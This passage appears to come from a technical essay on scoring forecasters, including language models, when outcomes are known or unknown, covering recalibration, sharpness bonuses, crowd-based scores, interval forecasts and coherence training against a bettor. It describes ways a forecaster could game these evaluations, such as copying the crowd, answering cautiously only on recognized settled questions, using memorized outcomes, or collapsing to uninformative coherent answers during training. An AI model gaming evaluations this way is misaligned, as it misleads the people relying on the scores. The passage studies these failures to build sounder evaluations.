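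The evaluator can also avoid choosing bins by using isotonic regression, which replaces the forecasts with the non-decreasing set of probabilities that has the lowest Brier score on the settled questions. It sorts the questions by forecast and merges neighbouring groups whenever the lower group has the higher frequency of "yes". If five questions, from lowest forecast to highest, turned out no, yes, no, yes and yes, the second and third merge into a group with a frequency of 0.5, and the corrected forecasts are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. As Berta and colleagues note, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2021) used the Brier score of the corrected forecasts to measure how well forecasts discriminate, an approach known as CORP.

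Five questions are too few to justify probabilities of 0 and 1, so isotonic regression also produces spurious resolution when the evaluator fits and scores it on the same questions. If all the forecasts differ and carry no information, the expected amount is *b*(1 − *b*)/*N* times the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*. For 200 questions this sum is about 4.9, whereas the corresponding factor for the ten bins is 9, so the spurious resolution falls from 0.011 to about 0.006. Isotonic regression cannot give the backwards forecaster any resolution, because its fitted probabilities never decrease as the forecasts increase.

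Another solution is to score the corrected forecasts on questions that were not used to learn the correction. Berta and colleagues estimate the refinement loss as the loss that remains after recalibration, and the calibration loss as the reduction from recalibrating. They recalibrate by temperature scaling, which multiplies the log-odds of every forecast, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by a single number learned from the data. Learning only one number limits how much the method can fit noise. An evaluator can learn this number on half of the settled questions, score the recalibrated forecasts on the other half, and then swap the halves.

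A restricted correction may not remove all the calibration loss. For the overconfident forecaster, the best multiplier is about 0.41, which turns 0.95 and 0.02 into 0.77 and 0.17 and leaves a Brier score of 0.155 instead of 0.15. Adding a learned constant to the log-odds recovers 0.7 and 0.1 exactly. Temperature scaling doesn't change the constant-half forecaster, because the log-odds of 0.5 are zero, so its estimated refinement loss is 0.25 instead of the true 0.24. These errors make a forecaster look less informative than it is, which is the safer direction for a requirement meant to exclude uninformative forecasters.

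### Testing for resolution

Even an unbiased estimate can be well above zero by chance. In the example with ten bins and 200 questions, the uncorrected resolution of an empty forecaster exceeds 0.020 about one time in twenty. A permutation test accounts for this. The evaluator shuffles the outcomes among the questions, leaving the forecasts in place, and recomputes the resolution. After several thousand shuffles, the *p*-value is the share of shuffles with a resolution at least as high as the original. Shuffling destroys any link between forecasts and outcomes, so the shuffled values show what an empty forecaster would get with the same forecasts and number of "yes" answers. Any bias from binning or isotonic regression affects the original and shuffled values equally.

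The ordinary test shows whether the forecaster knows more than the overall base rate. Shuffling outcomes only within each reference class shows whether it knows more than the class frequencies. In the legislative version of the running example, the informed forecaster would pass the first test easily and fail the second. When questions share a cause, such as 30 questions about one election, the evaluator should move their outcomes together, because treating them as 30 independent successes would make a single lucky guess look like knowledge.

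An evaluator needs more questions when the forecaster knows less. If a forecaster sorts questions into two equal groups with frequencies of 0.7 and 0.1, about 20 questions give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If the frequencies are 0.5 and 0.3, the resolution is only 0.01 and the evaluator needs about 190 questions.

Resolution and skill should be separate requirements, because failing them calls for different responses. With 200 questions, the informed forecaster's advantage over the base rate in Brier score would be 0.09 (95% interval about 0.06 to 0.12). The overconfident forecaster's advantage would be 0.056 (about 0.001 to 0.11). In many samples of this size, the overconfident forecaster would not beat the base rate significantly, but it would still pass the permutation test easily. An evaluator should recalibrate such a forecaster and test it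 again, but should reject one that has no detectable resolution on a sample large enough to reveal it.

### Do language models hedge?

Recalibration matters in practice because language models may lose much of their score by being too cautious. Alur and colleagues report that the models hedge towards 0.5, for example giving 0.6 to an event whose true probability is 0.85. They suggest, without testing it, that the cause is probably reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. They also found that changing the prompts mostly failed to fix the hedging.

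Their two examples, both from OpenAI's o3, are suggestive at best. Asked whether a swimmer's world record would survive another month, the model estimated 98%, then lowered this to 97% to hedge against unlikely events. Asked whether an index of corporate bonds would rise over a month, it started from a historical frequency of about 61% and ended at 60%. Both events happened, but a single outcome cannot show that 60% was too low. The second forecast also looks more like a base rate than a hedge.

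The effect of a correction on many questions is better evidence. Alur and colleagues used Platt scaling, which here replaces a forecast *p* with

*p*ᵃ/(*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ).

The correction multiplies the log-odds by *a*, and any *a* above 1 pushes forecasts away from 0.5. The value used, *a* = √3, came from earlier theoretical work, not from fitting to the test questions. On 498 ForecastBench questions, the average of ten runs had a Brier score of 0.1140 before the correction and 0.1076 after it. The superforecasters scored 0.1110, so the correction moved the system from behind them to slightly ahead, although the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the gain came from forecasts between 0.2 and 0.4 and between 0.6 and 0.8.

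Applying the same formula to the running example shows what this result depends on.

| Forecaster | Answers after the correction | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-step | 0.59 and 0.13 | 0.1725 | 0.157 |
| Informed | 0.81 and 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.159 |
| Overconfident | 0.99 and 0.001 | 0.184 | 0.198 |
| Base-rate | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.245 |
| Constant-half | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

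Only the half-step forecaster gains, because it is the only one that separates the questions but understates the difference between them. The empty forecasters gain nothing, because the correction cannot add resolution. A gain from pushing forecasts outwards is therefore evidence that they contained information the forecaster underused.

Some of the caution may come from averaging rather than from the models. Averaging tends to pull forecasts towards the middle, as it did with the informed and base-rate forecasters, and Alur and colleagues corrected an average of ten runs. The superforecasters' median also improved when they pushed it outwards, with the best value of *a* at 1.72, almost the same as √3, so this type of hedging is not peculiar to language models. A comparison is therefore fair only if both sides get the correction. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, describes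 one model that beat the human crowd only after Platt scaling that the crowd's forecasts did not receive. Alur and colleagues applied the scaling to the superforecasters too, and their system stayed ahead even with the value of *a* that suited the superforecasters best.

Yuan and colleagues, from the same company, got the opposite result with a newer model. On ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026, Platt scaling worsened the Brier score of their GPT-5.1 forecaster by 1.68%. They corrected single runs, so the result is consistent with averaging causing some of the timidity, but the model and questions also differed, so the comparison can't show whether it does. Before correcting a forecaster, an evaluator should test on resolved questions whether it hedges.

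The correction also made their forecasts less coherent. Violations rose by 27.8% on groups of questions where exactly one must be true. With the formula above, the probabilities of a claim and its negation still add up to 1, because the formula is symmetric around 0.5. But if three candidates each had a probability of 1/3, all three would drop to about 0.23 and add up to about 0.69. An evaluator who recalibrates answers one at a time therefore has to repeat the coherence checks afterwards.

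## Penalizing empty forecasts when outcomes are unknown

Tests of resolution and skill require known outcomes. An evaluator whose questions concern 2030 has only the stated probabilities, and the equal-worlds forecaster scores perfectly on coherence. Several additions to the coherence checks can penalize an empty forecaster before the outcomes are known, but those that require the least information about the world are the easiest to satisfy by guessing confidently.

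### A bonus for sharpness

The simplest addition rewards forecasts for being far from 0.5. Dragonevskiy measures this distance as

informativeness = 1 − H(*p*)/H(0.5),

where H(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) is the entropy of the forecast. A forecast of 0.5 has an informativeness of 0, and a forecast of 0 or 1 has an informativeness of 1. The table gives each forecaster's average over the 1,000 questions, including one that answers "no" to everything with certainty.

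| Forecaster | Informativeness | Log skill against constant-half | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-half | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Base-rate | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Half-step | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.1725 |
| Informed | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Coin-swayed | 0.32 | −0.33 | 0.33 |
| Overconfident | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.184 |
| Certain "no" | 1 | unlimited loss | 0.40 |

The measure separates the informed forecaster from the two empty ones, but it ranks the overconfident forecaster above the informed one, even though the overconfident forecaster has a worse Brier score. The middle column shows why. If a forecast *p* is the right probability, its expected log penalty is H(*p*), while a forecast of 0.5 always has a log penalty of H(0.5). Informativeness is therefore the log skill that a forecaster would have if all its probabilities were right. The informed forecaster's probabilities are right, so its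 informativeness equals its actual log skill. The overconfident forecaster has an informativeness of 0.79, but its actual log skill is only 0.03.

Giving the bonus a smaller weight does not help. A forecaster who is certain of one arbitrary world has an arbitrage profit of zero and an informativeness of 1. Both are the best possible values, so no forecast can score higher at any weight. For the 1,000 unrelated questions, 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such forecasts tie for the best score, and only one of them describes the real world.

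Contrast-consistent search trains a small classifier on a language model's internal activations to separate true claims from false ones without labels. It includes a confidence term because the classifier could otherwise satisfy the method's consistency condition by assigning a probability of 0.5 to both a claim and its negation.

Dragonevskiy's preprint reports a case of confident guessing in an actual model. It tested four small language models on statements about real subjects, such as capitals and mountain heights, and about invented ones. Qwen2.5-7B had a median arbitrage profit of 0.0001 on the main set of checks, and its informativeness was close to 1 on almost every type of question. A coherence score with a sharpness bonus would have ranked it near the top. But on checks comparing its answers to claims, negations and paraphrases about mountain heights and river lengths, the median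 profit was 0.43 to 0.48. A bettor can guarantee at most 0.5 on two such answers, so the model often gave contradictory answers with near certainty.

SmolLM3-3B, by contrast, scored 0.34 to 0.48 higher on informativeness for real subjects than for invented ones, where 0.5 is usually the honest answer. An evaluator can make the same comparison by including questions nobody could answer, such as the result of an election in a made-up town. A forecaster that is equally sharp on both kinds is probably guessing. The comparison would miss a forecaster that recognizes invented names and hedges only on those.

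### Richer questions and responses to evidence

An evaluator can also keep the same score but ask questions that are harder to answer coherently without thinking. One way is to ask for the probability of each outcome in a partition, which is a set of outcomes of which exactly one must occur. If a forecaster gives the same number *c* to each of the *k* outcomes, a bettor can guarantee a profit of |*c* − 1/*k*| per unit staked. This profit is zero only if *c* = 1/*k*, so any constant answer loses money on at least one of two partitions of different sizes. With partitions of 2 and 10 outcomes, the bettor can guarantee at least 0.2 per unit staked on one of them, whatever number the forecaster repeats.

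Andrews suggests building the whole question set from detailed combinations of events and groups of those combinations. One example uses rain in Boston, rain in New York and an hour of sun in Boston. These three events have 8 combinations, which form 254 possible groups, excluding the empty group, which is impossible, and the group of all 8, which is certain. Andrews also recommends giving the model one role throughout, such as a weather forecaster, because answers given in different roles need not agree.

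The equal-worlds forecaster gives each of the 8 combinations a probability of 1/8 and passes the coherence tests. It also gives rain in Boston a probability of 0.5, and would give the same for a city in the Sahara. The evaluator can detect it by changing the subject of the questions while keeping their logical structure. If the answers never change with the subject, they depend only on the structure. A table of historical frequencies passes this test, since it gives rain a lower probability in the Sahara.

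A common-sense review like FutureSearch's would also catch the equal-worlds forecaster, which would answer 1/3 for Austria on its pair of invasion questions. But the score would then depend on the reviewer's own knowledge.

A forecaster that quotes sensible frequencies can pass all of this, but it fails the evidence test, which requires forecasts to move in response to relevant text and not to irrelevant text. The evaluator should use that test only as pass/fail, because a bonus for movement would give the overconfident forecaster 0.2235 and the informed one 0.09, repeating the error of the sharpness bonus.

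### A market price in place of the outcome

When people are betting on the same questions, the evaluator can score each forecast against the market price instead of the outcome. *ForecastBench* (2024) does this for unsettled market questions. It scores a forecast by its squared distance from the crowd's forecast on the previous day, and replaces the crowd's forecast with the real outcome once it is known.

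How well this works depends on the crowd. Each of the last three columns in the table below gives the average squared distance to a different crowd.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Crowd says 0.7 or 0.1 | Crowd says 0.55 or 0.25 | Crowd says 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.15 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.09 |
| Overconfident | 0.184 | 0.034 | 0.106 | 0.223 |
| Base-rate | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.0225 | 0 |
| Constant-half | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.0325 | 0.01 |

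If the crowd knows as much as the informed forecaster, the distance equals the Brier score minus 0.15 in every row, so the ranking is correct. If the crowd is cautious and uses only half the evidence, the informed and base-rate forecasters tie. If the crowd knows only the base rate, the informed forecaster ranks behind both empty ones.

The condition for a fair comparison follows from expanding the squares. For two forecasters *p*₁ and *p*₂, a price *m* and an outcome *y*,

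E[(*p*₁ − *m*)²] − E[(*p*₂ − *m*)²] = E[(*p*₁ − *y*)²] − E[(*p*₂ − *y*)²] + 2E[(*p*₁ − *p*₂)(*y* − *m*)].

The last term is the error from using the price. It is zero when the crowd's mistakes, *y* − *m*, are unrelated to the differences between the two forecasters. A forecaster that knows more than the crowd breaks this condition because it differs from its rivals exactly where the crowd is wrong. When the crowd always says 0.4, the informed forecaster's Brier score is better than the base-rate forecaster's by 0.09, but the error term is 0.18, so it appears worse by 0.09.

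*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that a system may beat a general crowd and still trail expert forecasters. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* reports the return from betting against the market as a separate measure because it captures an advantage over the consensus. However, calculating that return requires known outcomes, and a forecast's distance from the market price cannot show whether the forecast is better than the price.

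One remedy is to score forecasts against a crowd price from well after they were made. Suppose the crowd says 0.4 when the informed forecaster answers 0.7 or 0.1. The crowd then reads the same evidence and moves to the same answer. The informed forecaster's squared distance from the crowd falls from 0.09 to 0, and the base-rate forecaster's rises from 0 to 0.09. ForecastBench relies on this effect, arguing that crowd forecasts approach the truth as the settlement date nears. For a question about 2030, however, the crowd may take years to catch up.

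Another remedy is to correct the crowd's caution. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes proxy scoring rules, which score each forecast against an estimate built from everyone's forecasts. It reports a recommendation to first push the average forecast away from 0.5, because this makes it nearly unbiased in practice. Multiplying the log-odds of the cautious crowd's 0.55 and 0.25 by √3 gives about 0.59 and 0.13. The informed forecaster's distance is then 0.007 and the base-rate forecaster's is 0.054, so they no longer tie.

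Proxy scoring can also give forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) explains that it can reward honesty if all respondents consider the combined estimate better than their own. But a forecaster that believes the probability is 0.7 and expects the crowd to say 0.4 minimizes its expected distance from the crowd's forecast by saying 0.4. The score therefore rewards copying the crowd, even for a forecaster that is more accurate than the crowd.

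Surrogate scoring rules, which the 2019 paper also covers, relax the requirement that the crowd be better. They turn the crowd's forecasts into a yes-or-no guess about each outcome, estimate how often this guess is wrong, and correct the score for those errors. Suppose the guess is wrong 20% of the time, whether the true answer is "yes" or "no". A forecast of 0.7 has a squared error of 0.09 if the answer is "yes" and 0.49 if it is "no". When the guess is "yes", the corrected score is (0.8 × 0.09 − 0.2 × 0.49)/0.6, or −0.043. When it is "no", the corrected score is (0.8 × 0.49 − 0.2 × 0.09)/0.6, or 0.623. If the true answer is "yes", the guess is right 80% of the time, so the average corrected score is 0.8 × (−0.043) + 0.2 × 0.623 = 0.09, which equals the forecast's squared error for that answer.

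This method requires that the errors in the crowd's guess be unrelated to the forecast, given the outcome. A forecaster with its own sources can meet this condition even if it is better than the crowd, but one that copies the crowd violates it and scores too well. If the crowd's guesses are uninformative, they are equally likely to be "yes" whether the truth is "yes" or "no". The two error rates then add up to 1, which makes the divisor zero, so the method gives no score.

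Peer prediction needs no estimate of the outcome. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies it to language models, scoring each answer by how much it helps a panel of experts predict the other participants' answers. The score is the logarithm of the probability an expert assigns to another participant's answer after seeing this one, minus the logarithm of the probability before. A constant answer never helps, so an empty forecaster scores zero. The informed forecaster's answer shows which half a question belongs to, and therefore what the overconfident forecaster said. It scores ln 2, or 0.69, per question.

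The backwards forecaster also scores 0.69, because its answers identify the halves just as well. Two forecasters that both give higher probabilities to longer questions would get the same score, even if length has nothing to do with the outcome. Language models trained on similar text are likely to share such habits, so a high score among them may reflect a common bias.

### Letting sharpness count only after a calibration test

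A small set of settled questions can fix the main defect of the sharpness bonus. The evaluator tests each forecaster's calibration on these questions and counts its informativeness on the open ones only if the forecaster passes.

Suppose the 1,000 questions of the running example are still open, but the evaluator also has 200 settled questions of the same kind. Of the 100 from the likely half, 70 turned out "yes", and of the 100 from the unlikely half, 10 did. For each probability *p* that a forecaster gave, the evaluator finds the frequency of "yes" among the *n* settled questions that received it, and divides the gap between that frequency and *p* by the standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A forecaster fails if any gap exceeds 2.5 standard errors. All the forecasters in the table give negations the complementary probability, so their arbitrage profits are zero and the coherence test does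 not distinguish them.

| Forecaster | Answer and observed frequency | Largest gap in standard errors | Calibration test | Informativeness on open questions | Informativeness after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-half | 0.5: 0.40 | 2.8 | fails | 0 | 0.03 |
| Base-rate | 0.4: 0.40 | 0 | passes | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Informed | 0.7: 0.70; 0.1: 0.10 | 0 | passes | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Half-step | 0.55: 0.70; 0.25: 0.10 | 3.5 | fails | 0.10 | 0.32 |
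| Overconfident | 0.95: 0.70; 0.02: 0.10 | 11.5 | fails | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| Coin-swayed | 0.7: 0.40; 0.1: 0.40 | 10 | fails | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Certain "no" | 0: 0.40 | a single "yes" refutes it | fails | 1 | 0.03 |

Only the informed and base-rate forecasters pass, and the informed one scores higher, 0.32 to 0.03. The evaluator can then use the settled questions to recalibrate the forecasters that failed. This brings the overconfident and half-step forecasters level with the informed one and turns the remaining three into base-rate forecasters.

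A few settled questions are enough to expose extreme claims. With 10 settled questions from each half, it would already be suspicious if only 7 of the 10 forecast at 0.95 resolved "yes", since a calibrated forecaster would have three or more misses only about 1% of the time. The forecaster that always forecasts 0.5 would pass with 8 "yes" answers out of 20, but this does little harm because its informativeness is zero.

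Mild exaggeration is harder to catch. A forecaster that says 0.8 and 0.05 where the frequencies are 0.7 and 0.1 has an informativeness of 0.50. It would pass on most samples of 50 settled questions and beat the informed forecaster. The evaluator can prevent this by scoring each forecaster by the smaller of its informativeness on the open questions and its log skill on the settled ones. The exaggerating forecaster's log skill is 0.29 on average, below the informed forecaster's 0.32.

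Taking the smaller number also closes a loophole in the plain calibration test. A forecaster could pass that test by answering 0.4 on every question it recognizes as settled, then answer the open questions with arbitrary certainty. Under the plain test, its informativeness would be 1. It now scores 0.03, which is its log skill on the settled questions.

Memorized answers would defeat this rule too. A model that remembers how the settled questions turned out would have a log skill near 1 on them and could then guess with certainty about 2030. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* asks benchmark builders to check the training data for such contamination. A safer method is to mix the long-range questions with ones that will settle within a few weeks, collect all the answers, and wait for the short-range questions to settle. The model cannot have memorized outcomes that did not exist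 when it answered. The evaluator still has to assume that a forecaster who is calibrated over weeks is calibrated over years, which the coherence checks cannot confirm.

### Forecasts given as intervals

Some forecasters state a range of probabilities, such as 0.6 to 0.8, to show how unsure they are of the exact probability. In terms of bets, the lower end is the highest price at which the forecaster will buy a ticket, and the upper end is the lowest price at which it will sell one.

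Dragonevskiy restates a 1991 theorem by the statistician Peter Walley that extends de Finetti's condition to interval forecasts. A set of intervals avoids a sure loss exactly when some coherent forecast lies inside all of them. If a forecaster gives a claim and its negation 0.3 to 0.4 each, no coherent forecast fits, because the two probabilities would add up to at most 0.8 instead of 1. A bettor can buy half a ticket on each for 0.4 in total and collect 0.5 whichever is true. Widening both intervals to 0.3 to 0.6 removes the sure loss, because both then contain 0.5.

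A forecaster that always gives the interval from 0 to 1 can never incur a sure loss, because it buys bets only at a price of 0 and sells them only at a price of 1. It passes every coherence check, including the checks on partitions that the constant-half forecaster fails. But its forecasts are empty, since the interval contains every probability, so an evaluation must also penalize wide intervals.

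For quantities such as temperatures or film ratings, the interval score penalizes empty forecasts once the outcome is known. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (2025) defines it as the width of the interval plus, if the outcome falls outside, 2/α times the distance by which it misses. Lower scores are better, and α is 0.1 for a 90% interval. A 90% interval of 80 to 90 for a film's rating scores 10 if the rating is 85 and 10 + 20 × 3 = 70 if it is 93, while an interval of 0 to 100 always scores 100.

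This formula does not carry over to intervals of probabilities, because a yes-or-no outcome is 0 or 1 and never lies between 0.6 and 0.8. In *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2012) generalized the Brier score to lower and upper probabilities, but proved that no real-valued score is strictly proper for such forecasts. This means that no such score always makes the forecaster's true interval strictly better than every other report. They made progress only by also specifying how the forecaster chooses when the probabilities in its interval favour different reports.

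Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) prove in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* that if a scoring rule makes an honest report do at least as well as any other under every probability the forecaster considers possible, it must give all reports the same score. Such a rule therefore cannot penalize empty forecasts.

A score cannot penalize the empty interval, 0 to 1, if it makes honesty optimal under every probability the forecaster considers possible. A forecaster that believes nothing honestly reports 0 to 1, and the probabilities it considers possible include certainty of "yes" and certainty of "no". Its report must therefore score at least as well as any other, whether the answer is "yes" or "no". A forecaster that honestly reports 0.6 to 0.8 must do at least as well on average as if it had reported 0 to 1. But 0.6 to 0.8 never scores better for either answer, so the two reports must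 always score the same.

Singh and colleagues avoid this problem by involving the person who will use the forecast. She must reduce the interval to one probability before acting, for example by taking its midpoint. If she announces the midpoint rule, a forecaster that believes 0.6 to 0.8 can report 0.7 and get the same score, so the score does not distinguish the two reports. They therefore have her announce only a probability distribution over rules and draw a rule from it after the forecaster has reported.

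In a simple version with the Brier score, she draws a point evenly from the interval and scores that point. A forecaster that applies the same draw to its own beliefs does best by reporting them truthfully. The expected score of an interval with midpoint *m* and width *w* is

(*m* − *y*)² + *w*²/12.

The interval from 0 to 1 scores 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3 whatever the outcome, which is worse than the constant-half forecaster's 0.25. An interval of 0.6 to 0.8 scores only 0.0033 worse than its midpoint. Singh and colleagues note an earlier warning that trade-offs in scoring intervals can reward false precision. The same problem arises here, because a forecaster trying only to minimize its average score should report the midpoint.

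All these scores need outcomes. On open questions, penalizing only an interval's width would reward any single number, however arbitrary, just as the sharpness bonus rewards arbitrary certainty. An evaluator can instead extend the calibration test. On settled questions, the evaluator checks that the frequency of "yes" among questions given the same interval falls inside that interval, allowing for chance. On open questions, the evaluator credits each interval with the informativeness of the probability in it closest to 0.5. An interval of 0.05 to 0.15 scores 0.39, and any interval containing 0.5 scores zero, including the interval from 0 to 1, which always passes the calibration test.

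Dragonevskiy conjectures that a model trained with both a reward for narrow intervals and bettors who exploit unfounded precision would settle on interval widths that match its real uncertainty. The preprint's experiments do not test this.

### Honest ignorance

All these penalties seem to penalize a forecaster for expressing uncertainty, even when it is justified. A forecast of 0.5 for a fair coin has an informativeness of 0, yet no better forecast exists. Suppose an evaluator requires an average informativeness of 0.25. The informed forecaster passes on the 1,000 questions with 0.32. If the evaluator adds 500 coin tosses, its average drops to 0.22 and it fails, although its forecasts are as good as before. The requirement would give it an incentive to move its coin forecasts away from 0.5.

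The objection holds for any fixed requirement, but the evaluator can base the requirement on what a baseline scores on the same questions. A baseline also scores zero on coin tosses, so a forecaster is not penalized for saying 0.5 on them. On the other 1,000 questions, the informed forecaster scores 0.32 and the base rate scores 0.03, which shows that information about them was available.

A baseline also corrects the opposite error, which is giving high scores to uninformative forecasts of rare events. If only 5% of the questions in a group turn out "yes", the base-rate forecaster has an informativeness of 0.71 without knowing anything about the individual questions. Replacing H(0.5) in the formula with H(*b*), where *b* is the group's base rate, gives this forecaster 0 in every group. The informed forecaster gets 0.30 on the running example.

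On open questions, the evaluator has to estimate *b* from past data, and the estimate may be wrong. If the evaluator uses 0.05 and a forecaster answers 0.2 because circumstances have changed, the formula gives −1.5, heavily penalizing what may be the better forecast. A negative value is therefore a reason to examine the forecaster's argument, but only outcomes can show whether the forecast was better than the evaluator's estimate.

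The evaluator can also let forecasters decline to answer and use the baseline's forecast for those questions. ForecastBench's 2024 rules fill in missing answers to market questions with the crowd's forecast from the date the answers were due, although they require language models to answer every question. A forecaster that declines a question gets the baseline's score on it, so it has no reason to make up a forecast. The evaluator should report how many questions each forecaster answered, because one that declined them all would match the baseline exactly.

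## Training a model for coherence without losing information

A developer can train a model to reduce its coherence violations. This should help a forecaster that has some information, because correcting incoherent answers also makes them more accurate. But an uninformative forecaster has no violations to correct, so training can also eliminate a model's violations by making its forecasts uninformative.

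### What the nearest coherent forecast gains

Suppose a forecaster gives 0.5 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation. The nearest coherent forecasts are 0.45 and 0.55. Switching to them lowers the summed squared error from 0.61 to 0.605 if the claim is true, and from 0.41 to 0.405 if it is false. In both cases the error falls by 0.005, the squared distance between the original and coherent pairs (0.05² + 0.05²).

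Predd and colleagues proved that such an improvement exists for every incoherent forecast, and for squared error the reason is geometric. The coherent forecasts form a convex set that contains every world as a point. At the point of this set nearest to an incoherent forecast, the lines to the forecast and to any world form an angle of at least 90 degrees. If the angle were smaller, a short step towards the world would stay in the set and come closer to the forecast. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the incoherent forecast to the world is therefore at least its squared distance to the nearest point plus the squared distance from that point to the world. The squared distance to the world that occurs is the summed squared error, so replacing the incoherent forecast with the nearest coherent one lowers the error by at least the squared distance between them.

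Other proper scores have their own measures of distance, called Bregman divergences. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) gives conditions under which exactly one coherent forecast is nearest. For the log score, the nearest coherent answers to 0.5 and 0.6 are about 0.4495 and 0.5505, and the guaranteed gain is 0.010. The market measure gives the same violation for this pair, because a bettor who moves the prices earns exactly the improvement in log score.

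Dragonevskiy extends the result to partial corrections. If a developer enforces only some of the coherence conditions, moving to the nearest forecast that satisfies those conditions still lowers the squared error in every world. A coherence penalty therefore does not conflict with accuracy at the optimum.

Replacing a forecast with the nearest coherent one doesn't change an uninformative forecast that is already coherent. For example, a forecaster that always answers 0.5 gives 0.5 to both a claim and its negation, so the correction doesn't improve its forecasts.

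Training also differs from the correction in the theorem because it changes the weights behind all of a model's answers and can end at any coherent forecast, not just the nearest. Suppose the informed forecaster gives 0.7 to a claim from the likely half and 0.35 to its negation. Its expected squared error on the two is 0.4225. The nearest coherent answers, 0.675 and 0.325, lower this to 0.42125, while 0.5 and 0.5 raise it to 0.50. Both changes bring the arbitrage profit to zero, so a penalty on profit alone is the same for both.

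### Correcting answers without training

ArbitrageForecaster, which Paleka and colleagues built in 2024, replaces a model's answers with the consistent prices a bettor would choose, without changing the model.

The corrected answers can still be inconsistent with each other. Suppose the model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. Correcting the first answer with the second gives about 0.55, but correcting the second with the third gives about 0.65. So Paleka and colleagues applied the correction repeatedly to its own output. One round on all ten checks would take 49 model calls per question, and four nested rounds would cost about $2,500 per question, so they tested only a few checks.

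The table shows results for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on news questions after four rounds. Before any correction, its average violation across all ten checks was 0.030 and its Brier score was 0.185.

| Corrected check | Violation on that check | Average violation, all checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEGATION | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| PARAPHRASE | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
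| NEGATION and PARAPHRASE | 0.036 → 0.003 and 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| EXPEVIDENCE | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Violations fell on every check that the researchers corrected for. But correcting for NEGATION more than doubled the violation on COND, from 0.062 to 0.131, and raised it on AND from 0.006 to 0.035. A drift towards 0.5 cannot explain the rise on AND, because a forecaster that always answers 0.5 passes that check. The model may give too low a probability to negated compound questions, which would make the correction push "P and Q" too high, but nobody has tested this.

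The PARAPHRASE and EXPEVIDENCE corrections improved the Brier score. But both combine several answers, and averaging often helps for reasons unrelated to coherence. Paleka and colleagues did not count these gains as a reliable improvement. They left for later work a comparison with a model that simply reasons about the same related questions.

They also suggest training a model on the corrected answers. To make it harder for the model to do well on the checks without forecasting better, they propose drawing the checks at random, or having a second model look for checks the first is likely to fail.

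### Training against a bettor

Dragonevskiy's experiments of September 2026 put the idea of an opponent into practice. The preprint first argues that ordinary language-model training can itself produce incoherence. Suppose half of a model's training text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from one who denies it, and guessing the author from the writing style is right 60% of the time. A model that predicts this text perfectly gives the claim a probability of 0.6 in one style and 0.4 in the other. A bettor can sell a ticket at 60 cents in the first style, buy one at 40 cents in the second, and keep 20 cents whether or not the claim is true. More data would not remove the difference, because both probabilities correctly describe the text.

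Before training anything, Dragonevskiy planned to end the project if the median arbitrage profit was below 0.05 for all four untrained models. The medians ranged from 0 to 0.024, which met this condition, but the work continued because later analysis found larger violations when the same statement appeared once as a yes-or-no question in Russian and once as a true-or-false question in English. The average guaranteed profit between these formats was 0.15 for the smallest model. Since this analysis came after the fact, each training experiment had its own success criteria, written down beforehand.

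The first experiment used the open-weight model Qwen2.5-1.5B. A control version was trained only to answer factual questions correctly. A second version was trained on the same data with an added penalty, equal to the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by combining bets on two of the model's answers. If the model gives a claim probability *p* and its negation probability *p*′, the penalty is |*p* + *p*′ − 1|/2. For one statement in two formats, it is half the difference between the answers.

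Over four runs that differed only in their random seeds, the median violation on negations fell from 0.237 in the untrained model to 0.003, while the control's rose to 0.331. But half of the penalized runs collapsed, and their accuracy on questions that required chaining two comparisons fell to chance. Some answered 0.5 to everything, and others gave extreme, mutually consistent answers unrelated to the truth. A run that did not collapse reached a violation of 0.006 with 85.5% accuracy on facts, so the four-run average describes neither outcome well.

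The second experiment added an anchor, a term that ties some of the answers to known truth. The model now minimized

task loss + λ × bettor's profit + μ × (*p* − *t*)²,

where *t* is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. The anchor covered the statements the bettor could trade on whenever their truth was known, including the negations, but left out statements about invented things, where 0.5 is the honest answer. With μ = 0.5, answering 0.5 everywhere costs 0.125 per anchored statement, and being certain at random costs 0.25 on average. The bettor's penalty is zero in both cases, so the anchor makes collapse expensive.

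The table gives averages over runs. The "penalty only" column comes from the first experiment and the other columns from later ones. The experiments began from the same untrained model, whose measurements differed only slightly between experiments.

| | Untrained | Control | Penalty only | Anchor only | Penalty and anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation on negations (median) | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.003 | 0.118 | 0.0015 |
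| Profit between formats (mean) | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.043 | 0.137 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on facts | 0.553 | 0.832 | 0.789 | not given | 0.848 |
| Accuracy on chained comparisons | 0.730 | 0.940 | 0.704 | not given | 0.914 |

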